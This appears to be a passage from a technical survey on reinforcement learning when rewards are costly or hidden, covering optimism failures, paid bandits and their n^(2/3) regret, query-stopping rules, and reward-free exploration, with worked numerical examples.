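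Kazemipour and colleagues replace optimism with pessimism for rewards the agent can never see. Once the agent has tried hard enough to see a reward and failed, it assumes the reward is the lowest possible. In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent can never see. The third path might lead to a treasure chest, but the agent treats it as if it led to a snake and takes the gold.

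This pessimism may make the agent give up on a reward that it could see with some effort. The remedy is to add a second optimistic learner that guides the agent to places where it can see rewards it hasn't yet seen. This learner avoids the original fault because the agent always sees whether it received a number or a blank. The agent can therefore correct false optimism about getting to see a reward, though not about the reward itself.

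### The corridor with a button and two coins

In an active reinforcement learning problem, the agent can pay to see a reward immediately, but in other problems it has to prepare in advance. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the second kind of problem with a corridor of cells. A coin in the leftmost cell gives a small reward, a coin in the rightmost cell gives a large one, and the other cells give nothing. The agent starts in the second cell from the left.

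If the agent can see all rewards, optimism works well. The agent goes to the nearest coin, learns that it is worth less than its optimistic estimate, and tries elsewhere until it finds the large coin.

In the harder version, the agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button costs something. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, since an unseen coin still counts. But the agent can't know which coin is large until it has pushed the button at least once. An optimistic agent that knows the button is costly compares three plans:

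- Push the button and collect the right coin.
- Collect the right coin without pushing the button.
- Collect the left coin without pushing the button.

An optimistic agent expects both coins to be worth the same, so it has no reason to press the button or take the long walk to the right coin. It takes the left coin every time without seeing its reward, so its estimate of that coin never changes. Suppose each coin could be worth 1, the left coin is one step away and the right coin is eight, and the agent discounts later rewards by 1% per step. The agent then expects a return of 0.99 from the left coin and 0.92 from the right. If the coins are really worth 0.1 and 1, it earns about 0.1 an episode when it could earn 0.92.

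Giving the agent more feedback along the way doesn't solve the problem. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty cell gives a visible penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin, so the penalties get smaller as the agent moves right. The optimistic agent still collects the left coin, and it now has an extra reason to, because ending the episode quickly stops the penalties. Dense rewards help an agent that has trouble finding a rare reward, but this agent finds the coins easily. It doesn't know how much the two coins are worth, and the visible penalties don't reveal that.

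Replacing each unobserved reward with a learned estimate doesn't solve the problem either. The estimate improves only when the agent sees rewards, and the agent won't push the button that reveals them.

Parisi and colleagues tested this on small grids and on River Swim, a standard test in which a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward. They ran Q-learning with several exploration rules, including optimistic starting values, bonuses and random actions, and repeated each run 100 times. With visible rewards and predictable moves, optimistic starting values worked best, as theory predicts. When the agent had to pay 0.2 to see a reward, or had to push a button first, performance fell sharply. In most runs the ordinary rules learned suboptimal policies. Only their proposed replacement, which steers exploration by visits and ignores estimated rewards, found the best policy in the large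 majority of cases.

Two of their results do not depend on the cost of seeing a reward. Optimistic starting values failed on River Swim even with every reward visible, because moves there are random and a few unlucky ones can make the agent stop trying for good. Performance also dropped when rewards were free but hidden at random half the time. The agent filled in the missing rewards with estimates that started near zero, so its high initial estimate of a coin's value could collapse before it had ever seen that value. The visit-based bonus has the same flaw.

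### Hopes that no evidence can refute

*Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable* (Ortner, 2008) had already described a case where optimism fails because nothing disproves the agent's belief. The agent observes everything that happens but is wrong about the dynamics. It is in state 1, where two actions give different rewards and neither can lead to state 2. The agent doesn't know this, and supposes that one of the actions has a small chance of leading to state 2, which it believes gives the maximum reward forever.

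If the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited time, any chance above zero of getting through is enough to keep it trying, even if the action it tries gives less reward. It expects to get through eventually and then stay, so the time it spends trying doesn't affect its average. Each failure lowers its estimate of the chance, but no number of failures shows that the chance is zero. Ortner compares this with the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that a scientific hypothesis be open to refutation. Optimism works because an agent whose optimistic belief hasn't been refuted is usually doing rather well, but in this example the belief is never refuted and the agent does badly.

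Ortner notes several ways to avoid this problem, one of which is to discount later rewards so that only a limited stretch of time matters. Suppose the actions give rewards of 0.5 and 0.2, state 2 would give 1 per step, and the discount is 1% per step. The worse action is then worth trying only if its chance of reaching state 2 is above about 0.6%. A common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible chance after $N$ straight failures at $3/N$, so the agent stops trying it after roughly 500 failures. Another solution is to assume that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out the example.

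Discounting doesn't help an agent whose rewards are hidden. In Ortner's example, the agent accumulates weak evidence, and discounting lets it act on that evidence. But an agent that pulls arm B 500 times without querying sees no rewards, so its estimate stays the same. A few queries could show that the estimate is too high, but optimism gives the agent no reason to make them.

A more general argument comes from the study of *partial monitoring*, where what a learner sees after an action may differ from what it gains or loses, as with the spam filter. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) describes partial monitoring as a well-known case where optimism fails, because the learner may need to take extra actions purely to gain information. The paper then shows that optimism can also do badly when the learner sees every reward.

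Their example is a *linear bandit*, in which an arm is a pair of known numbers and its average reward is a weighted sum of the two, with weights the learner doesn't know. There are three arms:

- Arm 1 is $(1, 0)$ and pays 1.
- Arm 2 is $(0, 1)$ and pays 0.
- Arm 3 is $(1-\varepsilon,\ 8\alpha\varepsilon)$ and pays $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how cautious the learner's estimates are.

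Arms 1 and 3 are nearly identical, so telling them apart directly takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls of arm 3. Each pull loses $\varepsilon$, for a total loss on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. Pulling arm 2 loses 1 each time, but it directly measures the second weight, which determines whether arm 3 could beat arm 1. The number of pulls of arm 2 needed doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. An optimistic learner soon stops pulling arm 2 because its reward is clearly low, so it has to compare the other two arms directly. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes its loss larger than necessary by any chosen factor. Posterior sampling fails for the same reason.

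Both cases have a bad action that is worth taking for what it reveals, and a query in active reinforcement learning is such an action. Optimism does less damage in the linear bandit because the learner sees a reward on every pull. The learner loses more than it should, but it eventually finds the best arm. An optimistic agent that has to pay to see rewards can lose the same amount on every step forever.

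### Comparisons that teach the wrong thing

Optimism can also go wrong when feedback arrives every round without the learner paying extra for it. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study the training of language models from human preferences. A person sees two answers and says which is better. The person is more likely to prefer the better answer when the difference between the two rewards is larger, so a comparison gives information only about that difference. Each round, the learner updates its reward estimate and its policy for producing answers using all the comparisons so far. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from a reference model.

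Li and Yan first examine VPO, an existing optimistic algorithm. It draws both answers in each comparison from the current policy, and it is optimistic about how much better each answer might be than those of a fixed baseline policy. In their example there are three possible answers. Answer 0 is worth 1, and answers 1 and 2 are worth 0. Suppose the baseline always gives answer 0 and the early comparisons don't include it. The learner then remains unsure how answers 1 and 2 compare with answer 0. Optimism shifts the policy towards answers 1 and 2, so the next comparison is between those two and the learner gets no information about answer 0.

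Li and Yan prove that with probability at least 16%, the policy falls short of the best one by at least 1/2 on every round from the second up to round $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\lambda}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. The regret therefore grows in proportion to time over a period exponential in $r_{\max}/\lambda$. If $r_{\max}/\lambda$ is 10, the period is about 11,000 rounds. They mention that the best weight reported for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, was around 0.01 to 0.02. With a weight of 0.02 and a largest reward of 1, the period would be about 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds.

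Li and Yan show that an obvious fix, comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the fixed reference model, can fail too. If the reference model almost always gives a terrible answer, any decent answer beats it, so the comparisons can't distinguish the best answer from the second best. In their example, with probability at least 1/64, the policy stays measurably worse than the best policy for a period that can again be exponentially long, depending on how far the reference model is from human preferences.

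The failure in Li and Yan's setting resembles the one with query costs. In both, the learner is optimistic about a quantity that its own behaviour keeps it from measuring, so collecting more data doesn't reduce the uncertainty that drives its choices. The causes differ. Li and Yan's learner gets an answer every round and isn't avoiding a query cost, but it asks about the wrong pair. It will also draw answer 0 by chance sooner or later, whereas an optimistic agent facing a query cost never queries.

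The solutions also differ. Li and Yan keep the optimism but compare an answer from the previous policy with one from the current policy. They measure uncertainty relative to the latest policy, so that the comparisons address the differences the learner is unsure about. They prove that their method's regret depends only polynomially on the model's parameters, in a setting with no prompts and a fixed list of answers. An agent that has to pay to see its rewards must first decide to ask a question, so choosing better questions is not enough.

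### What optimism can still do

Optimism still works for learning the dynamics. The cleaning robot can begin by assuming that the study door always opens, and each time it finds the door stuck, it lowers its estimate of how often the door opens, whether or not it pays to see a reward. Bonuses for poorly known dynamics work for the same reason. An optimistic agent that never queries rewards can therefore learn an accurate model of the dynamics while keeping the same untested, optimistic reward estimates it started with.

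An agent can also keep choosing its actions optimistically while a separate rule decides when to query the reward. Optimism tends to send the agent to places with uncertain and possibly high rewards, where a query would often be useful, but it gives the agent no reason to query once it arrives. Krueger and colleagues built their agents this way, using posterior sampling to choose actions and a separate rule to decide when to query.

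Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, do the same for optimism. In their setting the agent always sees where its actions lead but has a limited number of reward queries, with no penalty for using one. The agent chooses actions optimistically and queries only if its uncertainty about the reward is large compared with $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the budget so far. With a budget of 100, that threshold is about 0.1, ignoring constants. In the two-arm example, the agent would pull arm B because its reward could be 1, query because it knows almost nothing about that reward, and return to arm A once the observed rewards were low.

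With a budget, even the plain rule "query whenever you can" does well if the situations the agent meets are random. Queries within the budget carry no penalty, so the argument that a query always looks like a waste no longer applies. Efroni and colleagues show that the plain rule fails when an adversary controls which situation comes next. Suppose the adversary presents one situation whenever a new query becomes available and a second whenever none is. The agent then spends every query on the first situation and never learns about the second, so its regret is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. Tying queries to uncertainty avoids this, because the agent stops querying the first situation once it knows enough about it and has queries left for the second.

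*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows why a learner has to query actions that look bad as well as those that look good. In its analysis, regret grows in proportion to time until the learner has queried the inferior arms often enough. Its algorithm tracks a leading arm and a challenger, and queries only while the challenger's highest plausible reward exceeds the leader's lowest by more than a set margin. Suppose the leader, A, has a reward of 0.5 and the challenger, B, might have a reward of 1. The gap is 0.5, and the learner queries. It stops once B's highest plausible reward drops to about 0.5.

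A query rule has to consider the value of a series of answers. Krueger and colleagues warn that an agent that queries only when the next answer could change its choice will stop too early, because a single answer rarely changes which arm looks best. Suppose B has given a reward of 1 on 8 of 10 queried pulls, and A's average reward is known to be 0.5. If the next pull of B gave no reward, B's average would still be 0.73, so one more query appears worthless. Several more queries might reveal that B's high average was due to luck.

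A rule that acts only when the agent reaches an uncertain reward also assumes that the agent can still pay to see that reward there. This is true in active reinforcement learning, but in the corridor the rule would act too late, because an agent that has reached a coin can no longer push the button.

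## How a price on rewards changes the growth of regret

An agent cannot use optimism to decide when to query. Other rules work, but even the best of them has more regret than it would if observing rewards were free. The increase can be measured in a bandit, where there are no dynamics to learn and any extra regret comes from the query cost.

Suppose the bandit has $K$ arms and lasts $n$ rounds. Let $\mu^*$ be the average reward of the best arm and $R_t$ the reward in round $t$, and let $Q_t$ be 1 if the agent queries in that round and 0 if it doesn't. Krueger and colleagues define the regret as

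$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\big)\Big].$$

An agent that knew the best arm would pull it every round and never query. Every query therefore adds $c$ to the regret, even a query on the best arm, whereas pulling the best arm in an ordinary bandit adds nothing.

### The cost of telling two arms apart

Suppose the average rewards of two arms differ by a small gap $\Delta$. An average of $k$ noisy rewards is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the agent needs to observe about $1/\Delta^2$ rewards from each arm to tell which is better. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses $\Delta$ on average, for a total loss of about $\Delta \times 1/\Delta^2 = 1/\Delta$. If the agent must pay $c$ to observe each reward, the total loss is at least $c/\Delta^2$.

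The agent could also pick an arm without checking, which loses $\Delta n$ if it picks the wrong one. The worst gap for the agent is the one where checking and guessing cost the same:

- In an ordinary bandit, $1/\Delta = \Delta n$ gives $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and a loss of about $\sqrt{n}$.
- In a paid bandit, $c/\Delta^2 = \Delta n$ gives $\Delta = (c/n)^{1/3}$ and a loss of about $c^{1/3} n^{2/3}$.

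With a million rounds and $c = 1$, the gap between arms that causes the most regret in the ordinary bandit is 0.001, and the regret is about 1,000. In the paid bandit, that gap is 0.01 and the regret is about 10,000. Detecting a gap of 0.01 takes just as many looks in the ordinary bandit, but those looks add only about 100 to the regret, because each adds 0.01 instead of 1.

### Query, then commit

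A simple plan achieves this rate with any number of arms. The agent queries each arm $m$ times, then pulls the arm with the highest average for the rest of the time without querying. The queries cost $Kmc$. Each estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the chosen arm could be worse than the best by about that much, which adds up to $n/\sqrt{m}$ over $n$ rounds. The total loss is about

$$Kmc + \frac{n}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

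More queries raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest when its derivative is zero, $Kc = n/(2m^{3/2})$, which gives

$$m = \Big(\frac{n}{2Kc}\Big)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{total} = 3Kmc \approx 1.9\,(Kc)^{1/3}\, n^{2/3}.$$

For two arms, $c = 1$ and a million rounds, the agent should query each arm about 3,970 times. The queries cost about 7,900, and the loss after committing is about 15,900, for a total near 24,000. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, give $\sqrt{Kn}$ as the order of the best possible worst-case regret in an ordinary bandit, which is about 1,400 here. The gap between the two widens as $n$ grows:

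| Rounds | Queries per arm | Loss with $c = 1$ | Order of loss in an ordinary bandit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 184 | 1,100 | 140 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,970 | 24,000 | 1,400 |
| 100,000,000 | 85,500 | 513,000 | 14,000 |

The agent still learns, since its average loss per round falls from 0.11 in the first row to 0.005 in the last. Lowering the query cost reduces total loss by a smaller factor. If the query cost falls to an eighth, the agent should make four times as many queries, and its total loss halves.

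These constants are rough, but the growth rates don't depend on them. If both arms give rewards of 0 or 1 with nearly even odds, the worst expected loss after committing is about $0.12n/\sqrt{m}$ under a normal approximation, instead of $n/\sqrt{m}$. The best plan for a million rounds then uses about 970 queries per arm and has a total loss of about 5,800. The figure of 1,400 for the ordinary bandit is just as rough.

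### Why no rule can do better in the worst case

A cleverer plan might seem able to beat $n^{2/3}$, but results on partial monitoring rule this out. In a partial monitoring game with finitely many actions and outcomes, the learner knows two tables. One lists the loss for each action under each outcome, and the other lists what the learner sees. It doesn't know which outcomes will occur. The regret of the best algorithm in the worst case can grow in only four ways:

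| Class | Worst-case regret | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | 0 | One action is best whatever happens |
| Easy | $n^{1/2}$, up to logarithms | An ordinary bandit |
| Hard | $n^{2/3}$ | A bandit with a query cost |
| Hopeless | $n$ | A bandit that never shows its rewards |

No game has a rate in between, such as $n^{0.6}$. Antos and colleagues proved this for almost all games with two outcomes. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) extended the result to any finite number of outcomes, except for some special cases when an adversary picks the outcomes. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) settled those cases.

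*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the classes by how much the learner must give up for information, which is a little in easy games and a lot in hard ones. The amount that matters is what it gives up when it can't decide between two actions. In an easy game, it can compare them by playing those two, or others that are just as good when the two are tied, while in a hard game it has to play something worse.

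Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate this with the spam filter described earlier, which can either guess or answer "don't know". Answering "don't know" loses $c$ but reveals the true label. The filter most needs labels when about half the emails are spam, where either guess loses 0.5 on average. If $c$ is 0, the filter can always answer "don't know" and has no regret. If $c$ is above 0 but at most 0.5, "don't know" is no worse than guessing when labels are most needed, and the regret grows like $n^{1/2}$. If $c$ is above 0.5, the filter has to accept an extra loss to get a label, and the regret grows like $n^{2/3}$. Without the "don't know" option, the game is hopeless, meaning that the regret grows linearly with $n$.

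An ordinary bandit is an easy game because the learner can compare two arms by pulling them. In a paid bandit, the learner sees nothing unless it queries, and a pull with a query is always worse by $c$ than the same pull without one. This is true even when the arms are tied, so the game is hard for every $c$ above zero. A small $c$ makes the spam filter's game easy because "don't know" replaces a guess, whereas a query in the paid bandit adds $c$ to the loss from the pull.

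Lattimore and Szepesvári caution in their 2019 paper that the four classes describe only how regret grows with $n$, not the size of the constants. Tucker and colleagues supply the dependence on the price $c$ by proving that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $c^{1/3} n^{2/3}$ in a paid bandit.

The proof uses coins as arms. All are fair except one, whose average reward is higher by $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon = (c/n)^{1/3}$. An agent that makes far fewer than $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries can't reliably find the better coin, so it loses $\varepsilon/2$ on most rounds. Making $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries costs $c/\varepsilon^2$. With $c = 1$ and a million rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the agent either loses about 5,000 in reward or pays about 10,000 in query costs.

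### Looking at arms without pulling them

The agent in a paid bandit can query only the arm it pulls. One might suspect that this restriction causes the high regret, since the agent has to pull bad arms to learn about them. An earlier model shows that it doesn't. In *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), the learner can look at any number of arms each round, whichever one it pulls, at a cost of $c$ per look. An adversary may choose the rewards. The regret is at most of order

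$$(cK \ln K)^{1/3}\, n^{2/3} + \sqrt{n \ln K},$$

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The exponent is still $2/3$, even though the learner never has to pull a bad arm to study it. The second term is what remains when looks are free and the learner can see every arm on every round.

Recent work keeps this worst-case rate and improves on it when the problem is easier. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, give one algorithm that matches the worst-case bound and has a much lower regret if each arm's average reward stays fixed. In that case the regret is of order

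$$\frac{\max\{c,1\}\,K \ln K \ln n}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance which kind of problem it faces.

Regret depends on the gap $\Delta$ as $1/\Delta^2$ here, but as $1/\Delta$ in an ordinary bandit with fixed averages. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) explains why. Any reliable algorithm has to look at each inferior arm about $\ln n/\Delta^2$ times. In an ordinary bandit, each look adds only $\Delta$ to the regret, which cancels one factor of $\Delta$, but a fixed fee doesn't shrink with the gap. With a gap of 0.1, $c = 1$ and a million rounds, the looks add about 1,400 to the regret per inferior arm, compared with about 140 in an ordinary bandit. Both figures ignore constants and are far below the worst case of $n^{2/3}$.

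Baudry and colleagues also let the best arm depend on a context that the learner sees first, such as a description of the user who will receive a recommendation. If $d$ numbers describe the context, the worst-case regret is of order $(cKd)^{1/3} n^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. With fixed averages, one of their two algorithms has regret that grows only like $\ln n$, but its bound becomes very large if some context is rare. The other avoids this problem, but its bound has a $\ln^3 n$ term. Whether one algorithm can achieve $\ln n$ growth and also handle rare contexts well is an open question.

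All these bounds subtract query costs from rewards, which assumes that the two have the same units. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) objects that this is often impractical. A company may not know how many good recommendations an hour of an expert's time is worth. The alternative is to fix a budget of queries. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), in which a learner chooses which language model should answer each request, finds that a budget of $B$ evaluations over $n$ rounds multiplies the regret by $\sqrt{n/B}$. An ordinary regret of about $\sqrt{n}$ then becomes $n/\sqrt{B}$, the same form as the loss after committing in the query-then-commit plan. The units therefore affect how many queries to make, but not how the loss depends on that number.

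### Deciding when to stop

The query-then-commit plan fixes the number of queries in advance, so it makes more than it needs when the gap between the arms is large. With two arms, a million rounds and a gap of 0.5, a few dozen queries would usually be enough, but the plan makes about 7,900. An adaptive agent can use its results to decide when to stop querying.

In a bandit, the best strategy makes all its queries first and then stops for good, so the agent only has to decide once when to stop. This assumes that the arms' average rewards don't change. If an adversary can change them, the agent has to keep querying to notice.

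For arms that pay 0 or 1, dynamic programming can find the exact best stopping point, but the number of possible states of knowledge grows like $n^{2K}$. With two arms and 1,000 rounds, that is about $10^{12}$. Krueger and colleagues therefore propose an approximate rule, the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. It estimates the number $\hat m$ of queries in a row that would bring the second-best arm's estimated reward level with the best arm's. The agent queries only if

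$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times (\text{expected regret from committing to the best-looking arm now}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how willing the agent is to keep querying. Suppose $c = 2$, $\alpha = 1$, and the agent estimates that 8 queries could change its mind. It continues only if it expects to lose more than 16 by committing immediately. Counting a series of queries avoids the mistake of stopping because no single answer could change the decision.

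Krueger and colleagues tested the rule over 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best competitor, but it performed more consistently across the two costs. Two competitors that ignored the query cost when deciding whether to query sometimes did badly. In a test with six arms, the rule did slightly better than a stopping time tuned for that problem and was much less sensitive to its setting.

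Tucker and colleagues analyse three other rules. The simplest, *Fixed-N*, adapts an ordinary bandit algorithm to priced rewards. If the original algorithm's regret over $N$ rounds is at most $\kappa\sqrt{N}$, the agent queries in the first $N = (n\kappa/2c)^{2/3}$ rounds and then continues without querying. With $\kappa = \sqrt{K}$, this matches the number of queries in the query-then-commit calculation. The regret is of order $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$, provided the algorithm's average performance doesn't get worse after it stops querying.

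In practice, the result depends heavily on $\kappa$. Tests with two arms and 10,000 rounds used a cautious value of $\kappa$ above 35, which requires more than 3,000 queries, while $\kappa = \sqrt{2}$ would require about 370.

The second rule, *Worth-it-Width*, stops querying when one arm is clearly better or when the possible difference between the arms is too small to be worth finding. The third, *Delta Max Regret*, queries only while one more answer would reduce a bound on future regret by more than $c$. In the tests, Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width, and better when the gap between the arms was small. Neither Delta Max Regret nor the mind-changing rule was best in every test. The mind-changing rule stopped earlier but was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm, which adds more regret when the gap is large or many rounds remain.

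The same tests show that knowing when to stop querying isn't enough if the agent queries the wrong arms. One version pulled arms optimistically and queried every round until it was confident which was best. It did about as badly as an agent that never stopped querying, because it rarely pulled the worse arm, so it never learned enough about it. An ordinary bandit algorithm avoids bad arms to save reward, but when $c$ is much larger than the gap, the choice of arm hardly affects the total cost of a query. The agent should then query whichever arm will help it decide which is best.

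### When the dynamics are unknown

Making all queries at the start is not always best when the agent also has to learn the dynamics. Suppose the cleaning robot has 100 evenings left and a query costs $c = 13$. As before, a clean kitchen is worth 0.5, and a clean study is worth either 1 or 0.25 with equal probability. The study door is equally likely to be good, opening 8 times in 10, or bad, opening 2 times in 10. Learning the study's value is worth about 15 in total if the door is good and nothing if it is bad.

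When the robot gets through the door for the first time, the chance that the door is good rises to 80%. A query is then worth about 12, less than its cost, so the robot cleans without asking. If it gets through again the next evening, the chance rises to 94% and the query is worth nearly 14, so the robot should ask. It has learned nothing about the reward in the meantime, but its free observations of the door have raised the query's value above its cost.

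*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a regret bound for problems with many states and a more general kind of query. The agent never observes its reward and can only estimate it by running an experiment, which may take many steps and disturb the surroundings. Paying a fixed cost to see the current reward immediately is a special case. In one example, an agent shapes metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the result, but this sets off the machinery and ruins the work.

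Some of these problems are impossible to learn. Kosoy describes an environment with a good state and a bad state that no observation can tell apart. One action always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can average no better than 0.5 per step, while an agent that knew would earn 1. No experiment helps, even if the agent knows how much each state is worth. Kosoy therefore requires rewards to depend only on things that could make an observable difference, and proves that some experiment can estimate any such reward without bias.

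The algorithm behind the bound is a modified form of posterior sampling. Since posterior sampling alone never chooses to pay for information, the algorithm carries out a reward experiment between every two episodes. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so roughly $n = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most of order

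$$\Big(D\,(\tau + t_{\text{est}})\,(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest expected duration of an experiment, $\tau$ measures how much the agent's current state can affect its later rewards, and $D$ measures how varied the possible reward functions are. Ignoring the logarithm, the regret per step shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so the total over $n$ steps grows like $n^{2/3}$, as in a paid bandit. The result assumes that the agent can see its state and can recover from any mistake.

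The variety of possible dynamics affects only the second term, whose per-step regret shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. With enough time, regret from learning rewards therefore dominates regret from learning dynamics. Kosoy warns that the second term may still matter in practice, because a realistic model can have an enormous number of states. When about a million steps matter, the rate is 0.01 for the leading term and 0.001 for the second, so the terms are equal if the second has a coefficient ten times larger.

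## Exploring the dynamics without any reward

The cleaning robot can see where each action leads without asking its owner, so it could explore the building first, then ask about rewards, and then plan. To do this, it must learn enough about the building to plan for a reward function it has never seen. Theorists call this problem *reward-free exploration*.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its current form, which has two phases. In the *exploration phase*, the agent runs $K$ episodes, choosing a policy for each, and observes the states it visits but no rewards. In the *planning phase*, the agent receives a reward function and must produce a policy from its stored data without running more episodes. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 but are otherwise unrestricted, and an adversary may design them after the exploration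 phase. The agent succeeds if its policy is *ε-optimal*, meaning that its expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

The measure of success is $K$, the number of episodes. Reward lost while exploring doesn't count, so the bounds in this section, unlike those for paid bandits, are not regret bounds.

Jin and colleagues had in mind designers who adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want. Running an ordinary learner from scratch after every adjustment wastes data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds other cases, such as a robot arm that has to learn dozens of tasks, and a regulator who checks a deployed system against several safety criteria after the data have been collected.

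### A separate learner for every destination

Acting at random is not enough, because a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a far corner of the environment. Jin and colleagues instead turn the problem into many ordinary ones:

1. For each state $s$ and each step $h$, invent a reward function that pays 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 for everything else. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it for $N_0$ episodes and keep the $N_0$ policies it used.
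2. In each of those policies, replace the action taken in $s$ at step $h$ with a uniformly random one.
3. Pool the policies for all states and steps. Run $N$ more episodes, drawing a policy at random from the pool each time, and record every transition.
4. Estimate each transition probability by the fraction of times it occurred in the recorded data.
5. When a reward function arrives, compute the best policy for that function and the estimated dynamics.

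The first three steps make up the exploration phase. The agent can calculate the invented rewards itself because it always sees its current state and step.

For the robot, with four places and three steps, there are twelve invented reward functions. One gives a reward of 1 for being in the study at step 3. The best policy for it heads for the study and gets in 8 times in 10, so its value is 0.8. In general, the best value under an invented reward is $\lambda$, the highest probability with which any policy can reach the rewarded state at the rewarded step.

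The action in the second step is random because the invented reward doesn't determine what to do on arrival. A later reward function might make any of the actions available there important, so the data have to include all of them.

Jin and colleagues use the existing algorithm EULER as the ordinary learner because its shortfall shrinks when the best possible value is small. To find policies that reach a state about half as often as the best policy does, EULER needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\lambda$. If even the best policy reaches the state only once in 1,000 episodes, $\lambda$ is 1/1,000 and this factor is 1,000. A learner whose shortfall did not depend on the best value would need a number of episodes proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, a factor of a million in this example.

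### States that are too hard to reach

Seven of the robot's twelve combinations of room and step are impossible, such as being in the study at step 1, so exploration can't give the agent data about them. Other states are possible but so unlikely that waiting to reach them would be impractical.

Jin and colleagues illustrate this with five states. The agent starts in $s_0$, where it has two actions, and it stays in whichever other state it reaches. No action leads to $s_4$. The second action gives the best chance of reaching $s_2$, which is one in a million. The agent can reach $s_1$ and $s_3$ easily.

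They call a state *δ-significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the states $s_1$ and $s_3$ are significant, and $s_2$ and $s_4$ are not. Even if the agent is completely wrong about what happens in $s_2$, the mistake affects at most one episode in a million, whatever the policy or reward.

Errors in many insignificant states can add up, so the threshold $\delta$ has to be low enough to limit their total. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, where $S$ is the number of states. A policy visits each insignificant one with probability below $\delta$, and a mistake there lowers the return by at most $H$, the largest possible return. The total loss is therefore at most $SH \times \delta \times H$. Jin and colleagues set $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, which limits this loss to $\varepsilon/2$.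 With 100 states, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can ignore any state that it can't reach more than once in 200,000 episodes on average.

### Why the data work for every reward

For the significant states, the algorithm guarantees *coverage*: the data contain enough visits to everything that any policy might do. Let $P_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the same probability when the agent draws a policy from the pool. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every significant state satisfies

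$$\max_{a,\pi} \frac{P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The number $2SAH$ has a simple origin. One draw in $SH$ picks a policy trained to reach this state at this step. Those policies get there at least half as often as the best policy could, and on arrival they choose each action with probability $1/A$. Multiplying the three gives a probability of at least $\lambda/(2SAH)$. For the robot, suppose there are two possible actions in the study. The pool then tries each one at step 3 in at least $0.8/48$ of the episodes, or one in 60.

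The remaining step is to get accurate values from coverage. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, by Ridel and Cohen, sketches an argument that is easy to adapt. It starts from slightly stronger coverage, where the ratios above, summed over all states, actions and steps, are at most $SAH$ for every policy. If the agent can reach every state, the policy that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of its visit probabilities has this property.

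After $N$ episodes with that policy, the agent has about $N\mu_h(s,a)$ records of each action in each state at each step. Its estimate of where the action leads is then off by about $\sqrt{S/(N\mu_h(s,a))}$, adding up the errors over all $S$ destinations. Each unit of misplaced probability costs at most $H$ in later reward. For any policy, the error in its estimated value is therefore at most about

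$$\sum_{s,a,h} P_h^{\pi}(s,a)\, H \sqrt{\frac{S}{N\mu_h(s,a)}} \;\le\; H\sqrt{\sum_{s,a,h} P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}\;\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}\sum_{s,a,h}\frac{P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}} \;\le\; H^2 S\sqrt{\frac{A}{N}}.$$

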